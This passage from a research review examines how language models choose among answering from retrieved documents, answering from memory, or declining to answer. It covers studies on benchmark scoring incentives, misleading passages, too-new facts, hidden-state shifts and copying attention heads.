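The evidence for the Commit-Abstain Circuit is stronger, because its gates take interactions between components into account and random sets of the same size had weaker effects. The researchers also doubled the pool of candidates in three models and found that the circuit's membership stayed almost unchanged. But their ten repetitions used the same questions and changed only the starting values of the gates. To claim a unique location, they would need to find the same components again with different questions, ideally separately for each benchmark.

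### Scoring that rewards a guess

All these studies examine models after training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) offers a reason why training would make models lean towards answering.

Part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model whose probabilities match its training data in a certain average sense must make some errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, even if that data is error-free. In their simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so the result does not rule out a model getting all of them right.

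Later training could correct this by teaching the model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns p on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is always better. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

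Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

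They also tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent, but also cut correct ones from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of all four models tested, with and without a penalty for errors. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

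This experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours. It did not involve training a model under different rules, so it can't show that accuracy scores created the early push towards answering in the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Incentives to guess also can't be the full explanation, because the ten models in that study wrongly declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku even declines by default.

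Other parts of training can push a model towards declining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had confidently answered wrong, and Kazei found no such stage in the published accounts of Qwen3 or Gemma. Of the questions about later events that the models did not answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent and Qwen3-1.7B only 37 percent. The families differ in many other ways, so a proper test would be to train one base model with and without this stage, or under two scoring rules, and compare the margins.

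## What happens when a prompt is misleading or incomplete and declining is allowed?

Most studies give a model only two options. Conflict experiments compare the answer in the prompt with the memorized one, and experiments on declining compare giving an answer with saying "I don't know". An assistant with a search tool can answer from the documents it finds, answer from memory or decline. The documents may contain the answer, only look relevant or be wrong, and the assistant may or may not remember the answer. Developers call this setup retrieval-augmented generation, because the system retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt before the model replies.

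### Four cases

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by whether the answer is in the model's memory and whether it is in the documents. The table applies this scheme to the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, using invented documents.

| Memory | Documents | Example | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the answer | Contain it | Jordan, with an article about his basketball career | "Basketball" |
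| Has the answer | Lack it | Jordan, with an article about shoe prices | "Basketball", from memory |
| Lacks the answer | Contain it | Batkin, with a report that correctly calls him a tennis player | "Tennis", from the report |
| Lacks the answer | Lack it | Batkin, with an article about his home town | "I don't know" |

Shin and colleagues sort questions by whether the answer is in the model's memory and whether it is in the documents. To test memory, they have the model answer each question several times without documents, and count the fact as known if the share of correct answers passes a threshold. They then use GPT-4o to judge whether the documents state or imply the answer. When the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the documents, they train the model to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer, because a correct answer could only be a lucky guess.

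A report that wrongly describes Batkin as a tennis player also lacks the answer, so the right output is again "I don't know". But a model with no stored information about Batkin can't distinguish this report from an accurate one unless something else in the prompt reveals the error. Some failures on misleading documents therefore come from missing information, and a better internal mechanism could not prevent them.

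An ordinary probability also can't distinguish conflict from ignorance. Shin and colleagues use a method in which a network estimates an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K options. The remaining uncertainty is

u = K / Σ(eₖ + 1)

With two options and no evidence for either, the uncertainty u is 1. With 9 units of evidence for each, u is 0.1. Each option has a probability of 50 percent in both cases. The researchers make one estimate from the question alone and another with the documents, then use the disagreement between the two estimates in training.

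Other methods leave out questions that neither the documents nor the model's memory can answer. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains models to choose between the two sources but drops all such questions.

### When a passage contains a false answer

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions that each came with five passages. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the answer in a genuine passage with a false one and added four passages without an answer. For a question about who sang a song, for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The replacement worked cleanly for 532 questions.

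The study compared five policies:

- **No rule.** The model answers from the passages alone. The output format lets it decline, but the prompt doesn't say when.
- **Instruction to decline.** The prompt adds that the model should decline if the passages don't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning first.** The model works through whether the information is sufficient before it decides.
- **Comparison with memory.** The model also answers without the passages. If it is reasonably confident and the two answers differ, the system declines.
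- **Passage check.** The model again answers without the passages, but a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts that answer. If one does, the system declines.

The table shows averages over the three models and two question sets. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly from good passages under the instruction to decline, so this policy scores zero by definition.

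| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Correct answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to decline | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

When the answer was missing, the instruction to decline worked well, and no model answered more than 1 percent of either question set. With a misleading passage, the models answered between 14 and 74 percent, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. The instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage with a false answer seems to contain enough. Reasoning about sufficiency helped little because it is the same check done at greater length.

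Having the model answer again without the passages adds independent information, but a disagreement between the two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. Without passages, the models answered only 12 percent of the 532 questions correctly, so the memory they used as a check was often missing or wrong. On one question set, the comparison with memory made Llama discard 63 percent of the correct answers it had given from good passages. Differences in wording also cause false alarms, because the policy requires a word-overlap score of at least 0.8, and "Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" score only 0.67. The passage check keeps more correct answers, but it fails when memory and the misleading passage give the same wrong answer.

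The main result also reflects less badly on the models because their memory was poor, so they often couldn't have spotted the falsehood. The prompts told the models to use only the passages, so Setiawan counts even a correct answer from memory as a failure, while Shin and colleagues' scheme would count it as the right output. The study therefore measures only how well models choose between copying from the passages and declining.

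### When the fact is too new

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) lets models use both documents and memory. Its 1,000 questions come from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only the version of the wiki from 31 March 2025, which answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions. One is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

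Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, so it would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which was given no documents, made up a value of 8. Only Gemma's reply counts as correct. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial, because the model rejects something in the question that it has no way to check.

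The table shows averages for 27 models, some of which the researchers tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too-new questions correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Too-new questions met with a premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Documents made these models decline more often, whereas Setiawan's misleading passages made models decline less often. An old page about horse armour can make it clear that the model is missing information, but a false answer hides that.

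Further searches undid part of the benefit and hardly improved accuracy. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Models may have declined less often because of the extra text, because they were asked to judge their own documents, or both, but retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also made them decline less often.

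Larger models answered more accurately, but they were no better at declining. Without documents, step-by-step reasoning reduced correct declining in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none, mostly because models denied the question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know. This finding changes if premise denials count as declining. Models also weren't told in the prompt that the game might contain items newer than their information.

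Training a model to decline had a drawback similar to that of Setiawan's second pass. After such training, one 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined 89.3 percent of the too-new questions, up from 35.7 percent, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones.

### How documents change the hidden states

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) examines the internal representations of three models as they process different kinds of document. A relevant document supports the answer, a distracting one resembles the question but doesn't help answer it, and a random one belongs to another question. The paper also separates questions the model could answer without documents from those it couldn't. The table gives the results for Gemma3-27B on trivia questions, in percent.

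| Answer in memory? | Document | Base model: correct / wrong / declined | Chat model: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 |
| Yes | Distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 |
| Yes | Random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 |
| No | Relevant | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| No | Distracting | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
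| No | Random | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

The chat model almost always declined when it was given a random document, even if it could answer the same question without one. The base model kept using its memory, but it also guessed wrongly on most questions it couldn't answer. Other chat models answered more often than the first when given a random document. Llama4-17B still answered 39 percent of the trivia questions it knew, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 34 percent.

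These differences matched differences in the hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. Yeh and Li compared the vector at the last token of the prompt with and without a document. A relevant document barely moved it, while a random one moved it much further in the chat models than in the base models. The further the vector moved, the more often the chat models declined. In Llama4-17B, vectors for random documents formed a separate group by layer 23. Vectors for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely, which may be why distracting documents produced more wrong answers than random ones.

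Yeh and Li conclude that chat models recognise useless text and switch to declining. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The vector at the last token determines the first word of the reply, so a large shift in it may only reflect that the model is about to write "I" instead of a name. They also conclude, less plausibly, that later layers increasingly favour memory over relevant documents. This goes beyond the evidence, because relevant documents hardly moved the vector but still let Gemma answer 65 percent of the questions it had got wrong without them. A small shift can therefore be enough for the model to take its answer from the document.

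### Copying heads that lose the document

A model can also have an accurate document and contradict it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, traced this failure in Llama2-7B-chat with two scores:

- **Context score, for each attention head.** Take the tenth of the document's tokens that the head attends to most and average their final-layer vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the word the model is writing.
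- **Memory score, for each MLP sublayer.** Apply the logit lens before and after the sublayer. The score is how much the predicted probabilities change.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful replies than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the clearest difference tended to be ones whose weights copy the tokens they attend to. Late MLP sublayers had higher memory scores in hallucinated replies. The researchers conclude that, in these replies, copying heads fail to retain the document's information while MLP sublayers add too much from memory.

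In 77.5 percent of the hallucinations that the researchers checked, the model had attended to the right part of the document, but the information did not affect the reply. They suggest that suppression heads like those in GPT-2 small may have removed that information, but they did not test this.

Randomising the attention of 32 copying heads, or amplifying five late MLP sublayers tenfold, reduced the probability of faithful replies more than the same changes to nearby components did. Faithful replies therefore depend on the copying heads, but amplifying the MLP sublayers tenfold is weak evidence about the much smaller differences between ordinary replies. Strengthening the heads and weakening the MLP sublayers made replies somewhat more truthful, according to GPT-4o.

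The memory score may not measure memory. It was lower when the model could answer correctly without the document, though a measure of recall would be expected to be higher. The score reflects any change in the prediction, whatever the source. *LUMINA* (2025) also points out that the original study showed only that the scores correlate with hallucination, not that they measure the use of documents and memory.

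*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP sublayers made larger updates when two Llama models cited the correct source than when they cited a wrong one. Choosing a citation number is a different task from stating a fact, so both findings can hold. But strong MLP activity can't be a general sign that a model is neglecting its documents. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also reported that the method needed new settings for each dataset to detect hallucinations, and that simple linear probes often matched it.

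### A name that changes the weight of evidence

Memory might also affect how a model uses evidence in the prompt, even when it doesn't supply a competing answer. In a small, informal experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read about a fictional disease outbreak and had to say whether the information justified public health action. The model was more likely to answer "yes" when the suspected source was named Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, than when the source had one of 33 common names or one of three near-identical spellings. The increase was largest when the laboratory result was positive and smallest when it was negative, so the name's effect depended on the evidence. Activation patching traced the effect from the last token of the name to the token where the model made its decision. The experiment covered one famous name, one scenario and one model, so it is only a hint that recognizing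 a name can change how much weight a model gives the evidence in a prompt.

### An experiment with all three outputs

No published study appears to have traced copying, recall and declining through one circuit. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* includes questions with passages, but its margin groups copied and recalled answers together. The experiments that found directions for steering a model between prompt and memory did not score declining. Paraselli and colleagues count replies that match neither source, a category that can mix declining with other errors. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compares an in-context answer with "UNKNOWN" in a Llama model, but does not identify the attention heads responsible. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) covers three reasons for declining (ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety) rather than the choice between copying, recall and declining.

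Researchers can't simply combine results from two-way experiments. The invented logits below show the effect of removing a memory head that adds 3 to the memorized answer's logit.

| Document | Memory head | In-context answer | Memorized answer | Declining | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | Present | 5 | 6 | 4 | Memorized answer |
| False answer | Removed | 5 | 3 | 4 | In-context answer |
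| Irrelevant | Present | 1 | 6 | 4 | Memorized answer |
| Irrelevant | Removed | 1 | 3 | 4 | Declining |

Researchers would classify this head as opposing copying in a conflict experiment and as opposing declining in an experiment on declining, although it only raises the memorized answer in both.

A better experiment would use the same questions in all four of Shin and colleagues' cases. Researchers could train two copies of a model on biographies of different invented people, so that each person is known to one copy and unknown to the other. Both copies would answer every question once with a correct document, once with an irrelevant one and once with a false one. The false document is necessary because a correct document and a correct memory support the same word, so researchers can't tell from its logit which source it came from. When a copy doesn't know the person, its best guess without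 a document could stand in for the memorized answer.

At the start of each one-word reply, the researchers would record the logits of the in-context answer, the memorized answer and the strongest declining token. Two differences describe the choice:

source preference = in-context logit − memorized logit

answer preference = higher of those two logits − declining logit

Researchers would then remove or patch one component at a time, measure both differences and read the complete replies. If the model chooses a source separately from deciding whether to answer, some components should change one difference but not the other in all four cases. If most components change both, or switch roles when the document changes, all three outputs compete with one another, and experiments with only two options have revealed only part of that competition.
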